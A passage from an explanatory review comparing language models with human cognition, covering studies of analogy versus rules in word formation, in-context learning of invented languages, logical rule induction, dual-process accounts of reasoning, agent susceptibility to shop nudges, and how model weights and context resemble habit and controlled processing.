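Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes offered a third possibility by building a model that learns many narrow rules and scores each one for reliability. They found that people rate the "-ed" form of an invented verb more highly when the verb resembles a group of verbs that are all regular, such as those that end like "rush" or "laugh". This counts against a single rule that treats all verbs alike, but it does not by itself rule out rules, because a model with many narrow rules can also be sensitive to similar words.

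### Testing a language model with invented adjectives

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used Albright and Hayes's model to study how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns. GPT-J is an open language model from 2021 whose training text is public. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", so rules and remembered examples predict the same nouns. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary more, which makes them a better test.

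The researchers made up 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in the training text. They compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, using 12 different prompts. They also trained two much simpler models on real adjectives and nouns from the same text. The rule-based model applies the most reliable rule that fits a new adjective. The example-based model stores all the pairs, adds up how similar the new adjective is to those that take each noun ending, and picks the ending with the higher total. One version of each model counted every distinct word once, and another counted every occurrence, which gives common words more weight.

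The table shows how often each simpler model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The models made different predictions for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule-based model predicted "pepulativity", because its most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The example-based model that counted every occurrence predicted "pepulativeness", because "manipulative" is a similar word and "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also predicted "pepulativeness".

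Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J generalises by analogy with stored examples, but the figures support this only modestly. For "-ive", the difference between 68.8% and 66.2% is not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from "-ous". There, the best model matched GPT-J on only about seven adjectives in ten, and random guessing would match about five. The example-based model that counted each word once did slightly worse than both rule-based models, so using examples helped only when the model gave common words more weight.

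A second test compared GPT-J's confidence in rare and common real nouns. The researchers reasoned that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it would not need to store them and should be equally confident about both. But for all ten adjective endings they examined, including very regular ones such as "-ish", GPT-J was more confident about nouns that appeared over 100 times in its training text than about nouns that appeared at most ten times. The difference was larger for endings with more competition between "-ity" and "-ness".

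Hofmann and colleagues take the frequency effect as evidence against rules, even for the regular endings. It rules out a system that never stores regular forms. But Pinker's theory allows people to store regular forms without requiring it, and a model with both a rule and a memory for common words could show the same pattern. The effect is stronger evidence that GPT-J remembers individual words than that it has no rules.

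### A missing mental dictionary

People also seem to form these nouns by analogy, but not in quite the same way. Of the simpler models, the example-based model that counted each distinct word once best matched the majority choices of 22 native speakers who judged the invented adjectives. It matched their choices for 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" adjectives, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J and only 44% and 40% for the larger GPT-4.

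Hofmann and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people have a mental dictionary with one entry per word. A person who has met "manipulativeness" a thousand times still counts it only once when judging a new word, whereas GPT-J behaves as if each occurrence were further evidence. A second comparison is consistent with this explanation. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities.

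The volunteers were highly educated, while much of GPT-J's training text came from informal websites, so some of the disagreement may reflect different varieties of English. GPT-J and GPT-4 are also old models now. Janet Pierrehumbert, a linguist who worked on the study, suggests in the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* that the lack of abstraction helps explain why models need so much more text than people do.

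### Learning small languages from a prompt

GPT-J learned its word endings in pretraining. Ma and Xu instead studied in-context learning by putting small invented languages into the prompts of two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. They repeated three experiments that other researchers had run on people.

In the first, learners met nine invented nouns and their plurals. In one version of the language, five nouns formed the plural with "-ka" and each of the other four had its own ending. In the other version, only three nouns took "-ka", but they were the most common, so most plurals in the text still ended in "-ka". Learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

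| | Five of nine nouns take "-ka" | Three of nine nouns take "-ka" |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the learning material that ended in "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| New plurals with "-ka": adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| New plurals with "-ka": children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| New plurals with "-ka": o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| New plurals with "-ka": gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used the ending "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it, which fits the statistical account. Children behaved more as if they had a rule, adopting it when it covered most of the nouns and dropping it otherwise. gpt-4o's results went in the same direction as the children's, but it never adopted "-ka" as a general rule. It is doubtful that o3-mini's learning was implicit, since in 17 of 30 runs it could afterwards identify "-ka" as the regular ending.

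The second experiment used sentences such as "alt deech erd hift", in which some words may follow only "alt" and others only "erd". People quickly learned the word order and more slowly learned which words go together, especially when "alt" and "erd" were very frequent. Neither model improved over the four rounds of testing. gpt-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, and in many runs its explanation was that a correct sentence had to match one of the 24 it had been given. If that explanation is accurate, o3-mini was remembering examples without drawing analogies from them.

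The third experiment was the closest to Reber's, although people and models received feedback after every answer. Both models got better at telling strings like "XXVJ" from strings like "XXTJ" and, like people, did better on the simpler of two grammars.

These results do not favour any one account. The same model, o3-mini, matched frequencies in the first experiment and relied on exact copies in the second. The samples were also small, and differences between repeated runs of one model are less meaningful than differences between people.

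### Learning logical rules

English has no exact rules for many word endings, so they are a poor test of whether models learn exact rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models a task in which the right answer always follows from a rule. Their Brown University study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, appeared in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in February 2026.

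The task is to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". A learner sees a few objects at a time, for example a medium blue rectangle and a small green circle, decides which ones are wudsy, and then finds out the correct answers. The word's meaning is one of 112 rules taken from an earlier study with people. Thirty-four rules combine features of one object, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

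By the last quarter of the objects, people labelled 93.2% correctly under the simpler rules, compared with 98.7% for GPT-4 and 96.9% for Gemma-7B, a much smaller open model from Google. On the rules that compare objects, people scored 79.2%, Gemma 78.4% and GPT-4 73.7%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the far weaker GPT-2 scored 70.9% after seeing fewer examples.

High scores alone do not show that a model has found a rule, so Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the simpler rules, its stated rule agreed with its own labels 96.3% of the time. This differs from the learners in Reber's experiments and from people who had done this task before, whose descriptions were generally vaguer than their answers. But GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of the simpler cases and in none of the cases that required comparing objects.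 For the rule "one of the smallest", it proposed "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))". The researchers suggest that it was stringing together features of the objects it had seen labelled as wudsy, so its stated rule looks like a list of remembered examples.

To compare the mistakes of people and models, the researchers then trained Gemma further on people's answers and tested it on new sequences of objects. Gemma's predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, which starts with built-in logical operators and searches for combinations that fit the examples. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. A model that learns the right rules therefore does not necessarily make the same mistakes as people.

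This further training also helped Gemma with rules that were not in the training but used familiar logical parts. It hardly helped with rules about which colour was in the majority or minority. Loo and colleagues conclude that models can combine logical concepts, but they leave open whether a model's "or" works the same way as the "or" of formal logic.

In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), Jake Russin, a Brown researcher outside the study, points out that training on human language rewards models for imitating human thinking. Their human-like answers may therefore reflect principles shared with people or only imitation. Simple copying is less plausible in this task because its descriptions of objects are unlikely to resemble much of the training text, but training Gemma on people's answers makes imitation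 harder to rule out.

### Why the answer can differ from task to task

Both main studies tested GPT-4. Its choice of endings for irregular classes of adjectives matched people's less often than chance, but it learned simple logical rules about as well as people did. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. English has no exact rule for adjectives in "-ous", so similar words are a sensible guide, whereas a short rule captures the exact meaning of "wudsy". The adjectives also test what GPT-4 stored in its weights during training, while it had to work out "wudsy" from the context. Evidence that a model uses examples for the adjectives is therefore little help in working out how it learns words like "wudsy".

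Remembered words are not enough to explain how models handle sentence structure either. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who asked 372 people and several language models to infer from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete whole grammatical units. In "the old dog slept", "the old dog" is a unit but "dog slept" is not. The properties and positions of words alone could not explain the results. This is good evidence that language models represent the structure of sentences, though they could do so without applying explicit rules.

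The training material may also push a learner towards rules or remembered examples. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) used the same kind of task to train 530 people and a set of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Learners could apply a rule to new items or recall particular items from memory. Changing how varied and how repetitive the training examples were affected people and networks in very similar ways. This fits Aslin and Saffran's report that infants generalise more broadly after more varied examples.

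These similarities do not hold for every way of training a model. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland taught people and language models the same new material, training the models by adjusting their weights. People generalised well from it, but the models largely did not. The people who did best had actively looked for an efficient way to represent the material, a step that neither counting syllables nor storing examples requires.

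## Do language models think fast and slow?

People answer some questions immediately and have to work others out. According to dual-process theory, these are two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Researchers often apply the theory to language models by treating an immediate answer as fast thinking and an answer that follows a written chain of thought as slow thinking.

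### The bat and the ball

The standard example is a puzzle from the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

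b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. According to the dual-process account, a fast process produces the answer 10 cents, and people get the puzzle right only if a slow process then checks that answer.

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace such theories of reasoning to work by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the 1970s and 1980s. Later versions differed on how the two processes interact. Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that they run side by side and compete. Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman all thought instead that the fast process supplies a default answer, which the slow one sometimes overrides. Stanovich and Richard West argued that people with more mental capacity, and more motivation to use it, are better at overriding the default. Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, and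 Kahneman used them in his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Evans and Stanovich have since given up these labels because they wrongly suggest that exactly two brain systems carry out the two kinds of thinking. They prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, and separate the features that define each type from those that often accompany it.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it, without using working memory | Uses working memory, and can consider imagined situations separately from beliefs about the real one |
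| Common but not necessary | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, biased | Slow, one step at a time, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Evans and Stanovich warn against assuming that Type 1 processing causes every error, that Type 2 processing always gives the right answer, or that every quick response comes from Type 1 processing. Many comparisons with language models make at least one of these assumptions.

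### What would count as slow thinking in a model

Because a language model runs its network once per token, a model that replies "10 cents" straight away can do little computation before answering. If it first writes "2b = 0.10", that line becomes part of the context, and the model only has to divide by two. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compare this to a person working on a notepad. They regard producing a single token as similar to System 1, and producing a series of tokens that builds up a solution as similar to System 2.

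Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead calls ordinary language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time. He reserves "System 1" for models that choose from a fixed set of options without generating text, for example to decide whether an email is spam. A chatbot that immediately answers "10 cents" therefore counts as System 1 for Hagendorff and colleagues but System 2 for Roitman. One could also match the two systems to a model's weights and its context. Readers can predict little about a model from these labels unless they know which mapping the writer means.

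### Trick questions for GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The original cognitive reflection test was probably in the models' training text, so the researchers wrote 150 new problems of three kinds:

- **Price problems** like the one about the bat and the ball.
- **Rate problems.** If two machines make two widgets in two minutes, how long do five machines need for five widgets? The tempting answer is five minutes, and the right answer is two.
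- **Doubling problems.** A colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? The tempting answer is day 30, and the right answer is day 59.

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly failed without giving the tempting wrong answer. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" to a question about doubling. Two early versions of GPT-3 got 15% of the problems right, but nearly all of these were rate problems, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question. The tempting wrong answers became common only in larger models that could follow the problems, so a human-like mistake can be a sign of progress.

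The ChatGPT models usually wrote out some reasoning, whereas GPT-3 gave short answers. To test how much this mattered, the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompts for GPT-3-davinci-003, which then wrote out steps every time. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and its tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%. But other errors rose from 15% to 43%, so writing out steps often replaced a tempting error with a different one.

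The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%, which suggests that their success did not depend mainly on written reasoning. Even when answering immediately, ChatGPT-4 was right far more often on this test than people who took their own time.

Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the newer models had better intuitions because they had met similar problems in training. They tested a version of this idea by putting solved examples into GPT-3-davinci-003's prompt. Two examples raised its score on rate problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its score on doubling problems from 12% to 92%. Price problems took longer, going from 0% to 78% after 30 examples. But each kind of problem has a simple recipe. For the price problems it is

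answer = (total price − stated difference) ÷ 2

and for the doubling problems it is the total time minus one day. A model that has picked up the recipe may have no better general intuition than before, just as a student can learn the trick to one type of exam question.

A recipe doesn't explain the models' answers to the team's other questions as easily. In the "Moses illusion", people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark tend to say two, although the Ark was Noah's. The researchers wrote 50 questions that each contained a hidden false assumption and checked separately that a model knew the relevant fact. GPT-3-davinci-003 spotted 18% of the false assumptions, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and ChatGPT-4 88%. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and look for invalid assumptions, it spotted 54%.

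Michal Kosinski told Stanford's business school in an interview that models like ChatGPT have no "internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word (Reese, 2023, *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*). Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked. "Intuit" may also understate how much a model computes before it writes a single token. As Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks show, an immediate answer can result from several steps.

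### When beliefs get in the way of logic

The cognitive reflection test mixes reasoning with arithmetic, but much of the original evidence for two kinds of thinking came from problems of pure logic, in which people's beliefs about the world interfere with their judgement of an argument. For example, suppose someone argues that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the professors who read might not be students. People tend to see this, but they often accept an argument of the same form if it concludes that some students write essays. In a study by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

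In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on newly written problems of this kind. All of them were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the one that fit prior beliefs. As in earlier studies of people, the main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was true. People and models also tended to find the same problems difficult, and the models were less confident about problems that took people longer. Neither people nor models had much trouble with simpler inferences, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas.

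The researchers also used Wason's card task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

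In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Models also did better with realistic rules, but larger models were more accurate than people and made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule, whereas models more often picked an irrelevant card like F. When the researchers prompted a strong model to reason step by step, it did fairly well even on arbitrary and nonsense rules.

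A model's belief bias could be copied from the faulty arguments people have written. It could also help the model predict text, since most text describes believable situations. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations, but it does weaken one argument for building AI with two separate parts. Some researchers had proposed adding a symbolic reasoning system to neural networks to supply the missing System 2. Lampinen and colleagues found that a single network gave both biased and more logical answers, depending on the prompt. They leave open whether people have a separate control mechanism that models lack.

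### When more reasoning does not help

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that step-by-step reasoning is always best. They collected 2,000 questions, each with one answer based on a mental shortcut and one based on careful analysis. Cognitive scientists wrote the initial examples, GPT-4o produced more, and the experts checked and corrected the results. The researchers then trained copies of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one style of answer or the other.

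Llama trained on the analytic answers improved at arithmetic, with accuracy rising from 82.5% to 89.9% on one set of addition and subtraction problems. But its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 60.9% on a test of everyday knowledge that requires combining facts. Llama trained on the intuitive answers gained between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points on five tests of common sense and lost accuracy on nearly all the arithmetic tests. The gains in common sense are small, so there is clearer evidence that a more analytic style can reduce accuracy outside arithmetic.

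The intuitive, or "System 1", answers in this study were short explanations that relied on a shortcut, rather than immediate answers. The researchers had adjusted the training data so that both styles averaged a little over 80 tokens, because models can learn to prefer longer answers for their length alone. Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two styles, and accuracy changed steadily as the proportions changed. They describe this as a spectrum of reasoning, but a gradual change in the training data could produce a gradual change in behaviour whether or not the model contained two distinct mechanisms.

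Extra reasoning has also had mixed results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models three tests of this ability. HiToM consists of stories with deceptive characters and questions such as where Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Carl thinks an object is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The fairest comparisons involve the Qwen3 models, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off.

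| | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM, it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. The HiToM score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Some reasoning still helped DeepSeek-V3, which normally answers without a long chain of thought. Its score rose from 66.5% to 72.3% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

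Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation breaks down on complex social problems, but a limit on response length may explain part of the effect. Where they could, they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or around 8,000 characters of English. Many of the wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, so some may have been cut off before the model reached a conclusion. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose to 70.6%. Either explanation could account for the rise, since the model may have been making mistakes because it reasoned for too long or reaching the token limit before it could answer.

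The limit does not explain another result as easily. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options. When given the options, the models often compared them with the story in their written reasoning instead of working out what each character believed. A chain of thought can therefore contain shortcuts, which does not fit well with the idea that slow thinking follows rules and fast thinking takes shortcuts.

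Deliberation can make people's decisions worse too. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which long chains of reasoning degraded models' decisions where deliberation was counterproductive. In their own experiment, the researchers tested a more specific prediction of dual-process theory, about how websites influence the agents that use them.

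### Nudging a shopping agent

A nudge influences a choice by changing how the options appear, without ruling any of them out. Some researchers classify nudges by the type of thinking they are supposed to rely on. Preselecting a product is a Type 1 nudge, because a person can go along with it without thinking. A label about other customers' opinions is a Type 2 nudge, because it works only if the person takes in the information. Reasoning should therefore make an agent less likely to keep a preselected product and more likely to follow the label.

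Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 agents choose one of two products in each of six categories in a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. One group of agents saw a neutral shop, another saw one product in each pair already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent unaffected by the nudges would choose the promoted one about half the time.

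*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) then ran an adapted version 600 times each on Jev, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1, three of the "System 1 models" that choose among options without generating text.

| Share choosing the promoted product | Neutral shop | Product preselected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, no reasoning | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
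| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

The two effects of reasoning were small but went in the predicted directions. High reasoning mainly helped the larger language models resist the preselected product and mainly made the smaller ones more responsive to the label. Also as predicted, preselection influenced all three decision models more than the label did.

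The language models without reasoning do not fit this account so well. If switching off reasoning left only automatic processing, preselection should have influenced them more than the label, as it did the decision models. Instead, the label had the stronger effect, although using the information on it is supposed to require reflection. The comparison between the two studies is only rough, because the researchers had to change the task text and the browser software for the decision models. The models also differ in their design and training, as well as in whether they write text.

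Following the label may not have been a mistake. The agent's instructions were to choose its "preferred product", and high customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one carton of milk to another. An agent that follows the label more often after reasoning may have been influenced by it, but may also have used the available evidence better.

### Psychologists' doubts about the two types

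Psychologists disagree about what fast and slow thinking are in people, though the comparison with language models assumes that they know. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue against the idea that mental processes fall into two groups according to whether they are conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient. They say that nobody has shown these four features to go together. A process might be unintentional but conscious, for instance, or efficient but controllable.

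Evans, Stanovich and other defenders replied that the theory needs only one defining difference between the types, so the other features need not occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh object that such a theory would predict nothing, because calling a process Type 1 would give us no reason to expect it to be fast, effortless or prone to error. They also quote several passages in which the defenders list these features together.

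This dispute weakens many arguments about models. For example, the argument that a model will be biased because it answers quickly depends on speed and bias being connected in people. ChatGPT-4's short answers to the trick questions were fast and mostly right.

People's quick answers are often right too. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews studies in which participants answered each problem twice. They first gave the first answer that came to mind, typically under time pressure or while memorising something else, and then could take as long as they liked. Those who were right at the end had often been right from the start, whereas on the standard account of the bat and the ball, people who ended up with 5 cents should usually have started with 10. In another large study he describes, limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered accuracy on a range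 of classic problems only from 62% to 52%.

Even people who give the tempting answer seem to notice that something is wrong, since they tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on similar problems with no tempting wrong answer. De Neys concludes that intuition can often produce both the tempting answer and the logical one. He concedes that no experiment can completely rule out a moment of deliberation, because the theory doesn't say how long deliberation takes. *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* (Low, Butterfill and Michael, 2023) replies that research on how people track what others think offers plenty of evidence for responses that only one of the two processes can produce. Whether such responses exist may depend on the kind of thinking.

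More recent work suggests that automatic responses can also be more sophisticated than the theory allows. Suppose you always leave the motorway at Exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol, and then you hear that the station at Exit 2 is now cheaper. In three experiments with 2,572 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi's *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (2025) found that automatic preferences changed when people could infer that a different option had become better. Many psychologists had thought that your automatic preference for Exit 1 would last until you tried Exit 2, and that only deliberate thought could use the new information.

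De Neys also asks how people know when to stop relying on intuition. System 2 can't be triggered by a conflict between its conclusion and System 1's, as is commonly proposed, because it would already have to be running to reach that conclusion. If both systems always ran together, the conflict would be easy to detect, but people would lose the advantage of a fast system that takes little effort. De Neys suggests that intuition itself produces competing answers, and that uncertainty between them triggers deliberation.

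Ziabari and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they combined their two trained versions of each model. For each question, their method compares how uncertain each version was about the tokens it wrote and how much that uncertainty fluctuated, then takes the steadier version's answer. The combination did better than either version on nearly all the tests. But both versions have to write an answer before the method can choose, so it gives up the saving that fast thinking is supposed to offer. In commercial models, users and developers can set the amount of reasoning in advance. This avoids the problem, but it isn't much like a person realising halfway through a puzzle that it is harder than it looked.

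### What the written steps contribute

People don't always report accurately how they solved a problem, and a chain of thought, which consists of tokens the model predicts, may not describe the computation that produced the answer either. ChatGPT-4 could solve most of the trick problems without writing out any steps, so in many cases it may not have needed the steps it wrote. This may be true even when the steps looked like the source of its answer, as the algebra did for a price problem. GPT-3-davinci-003 depended more on writing, since it solved very few of the problems until it wrote out steps.

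How much written reasoning helps depends on the model and the problem. Newer models solve increasingly hard problems without it, so a task that calls for "System 2" in one model may need only "System 1" in its successor. Halimeh and colleagues asked their six models to count the letters in words, a task they chose as a standard example of slow thinking. The models got 80.3% right with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Most of the improvement came from invented words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorized.

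A chain of thought often helps because each extra token gives the model another run through its network and a place to store a partial result. This explanation doesn't require two systems. People get a similar benefit from doing long division on paper, because they can solve each small step at a glance and write down the results instead of remembering them. Antikythera's *Generality* suggests on these grounds that people too may have a single system that can work either in one go or in many steps. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber had already proposed that similar mental machinery could produce both intuition and reasoning.

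The Qwen3 models use the same weights to produce both immediate answers and long chains of thought. They therefore have no separate network for slow thinking, although training could still have created parts of the network that are active mainly during reasoning. For people, this shows only that one system could produce both fast and slow answers. The brain might work differently, with mechanisms for holding back a first answer that these models do not have.

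## Do weights and context work like habit, attention and memory?

Another way to look for two kinds of processing in a language model is to ask where its answers come from. Some come almost directly from the weights, while others depend on a rule or examples in the context. Researchers have compared the weights to a person's habits and the context to a goal the person keeps in mind. They have also compared the weights and context to different kinds of memory.

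### Automatic and controlled processing

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider published experiments in which people searched quickly changing displays for particular letters or digits. In one version, the target characters never appeared as distractors. With practice, people found these targets almost as fast among four characters as on their own. In the other version, the same characters were targets on some trials and distractors on others, and each extra character slowed people down even after long practice.

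Shiffrin and Schneider distinguished automatic from controlled processing. After long, consistent practice, a stimulus can automatically trigger a response with little effort, even when the response is unwanted. Controlled processing follows a current goal and can change as soon as the goal does, but it is slower and takes attention. When the experimenters swapped the well-practised targets and distractors, people did worse than they had as beginners.

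Pretraining gives a model a lot of consistent practice at predicting common continuations. An instruction in the context is more like a current goal. If the comparison holds, models should have trouble when an instruction calls for a response that conflicts with a common one. Unlike the comparison with fast and slow thinking, this one doesn't depend on a chain of thought, because a model can follow a habit or a rule when it produces a single token.

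### Two ways to continue "Marie Curie is"

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, compares a model's use of its weights to automatic processing, and its use of context to slower, more flexible processing. He gave an example on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. Given only "Marie Curie is", a model might continue with "the discoverer of radium", a fact stored in its weights during training. Given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", it will probably write "French", following the pattern of nationalities.

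The weights are the same in both cases. What changes is that the list shows the model which kind of answer to give. Some researchers describe this as something like Bayesian inference about the task:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sentence of this form calls for a nationality one time in ten. Suppose also that each example in the list has a probability of 0.5 if the task is to give nationalities and 0.01 if it is something else. After two examples, the two possibilities have weights of

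nationality: 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

something else: 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009

Nationality started as the less likely task and is now nearly 280 times as likely as the other. Sripada doesn't think a model does this calculation. Training could instead teach it a shortcut that usually gives about the same result.

Sripada acknowledges that every answer uses both weights and context, so he describes a continuum rather than a clean division. At one end, a stimulus leads almost directly to a stored response, as in "Michael Jordan plays basketball". At the other, the network must first build a temporary structure, which makes it more prone to interference.

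Where a model falls on this continuum depends partly on its training examples, as Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand and colleagues (2025) studied a form of in-context learning in which a model has to apply a pattern to tokens it has never seen, so stored knowledge about those tokens can't help. This ability appeared early in pretraining and then quickly disappeared, which shows that training on prediction does not guarantee that a model will keep a flexible way of using context once it has found one. The researchers produced a single model that used both context and stored knowledge with a method based on "active forgetting", which repeatedly resets what the network has stored about individual tokens.

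### When a habit conflicts with a rule

Psychologists often study automatic and controlled processing by making them compete. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. Reading is more practised than naming colours, so people are slower and less accurate on incongruent trials, where the word and ink colour differ, than on congruent trials, where they match.

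Sripada's laboratory adapted a human conflict task for Gemma 2B, a small base model from Google. The prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" strongly favours "red". The researchers then added a rule before the prompt that swaps red and blue, making "blue" the right answer. By Sripada's account, one set of causal pathways in the network supported the habitual answer and another supported the rule. The model also showed several effects familiar from human conflict tasks. Further training that strengthened the habit had the expected results. An unusually long rule had less influence on the model's answers, but this affected only the incongruent trials, where the habit and the rule lead to different answers.

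The long rule is the most informative of these manipulations because it would burden a person in the same way, and because it hurt performance only on the trials that needed the rule. But the habitual answer, "red", is in the context, just as the rule is. The weights supply a strong tendency to repeat that word, not a stored fact. The experiment is therefore better evidence that habit competes with the rule than that weights compete with context.

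*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a closer test of stored knowledge, in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. The old meaning interfered with the new one in all 11 open-weight model settings. The table shows the average interference for four versions of Gemma 2, measured in log-probability.

| | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 |
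| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 |

Instruction training was associated with more interference in the smaller model and less in the larger one, so it does not simply strengthen control. In the larger instruction-trained model, interference also depended on the prompt's wording. It was 3.46 when the prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a game and −0.32 with another wording.

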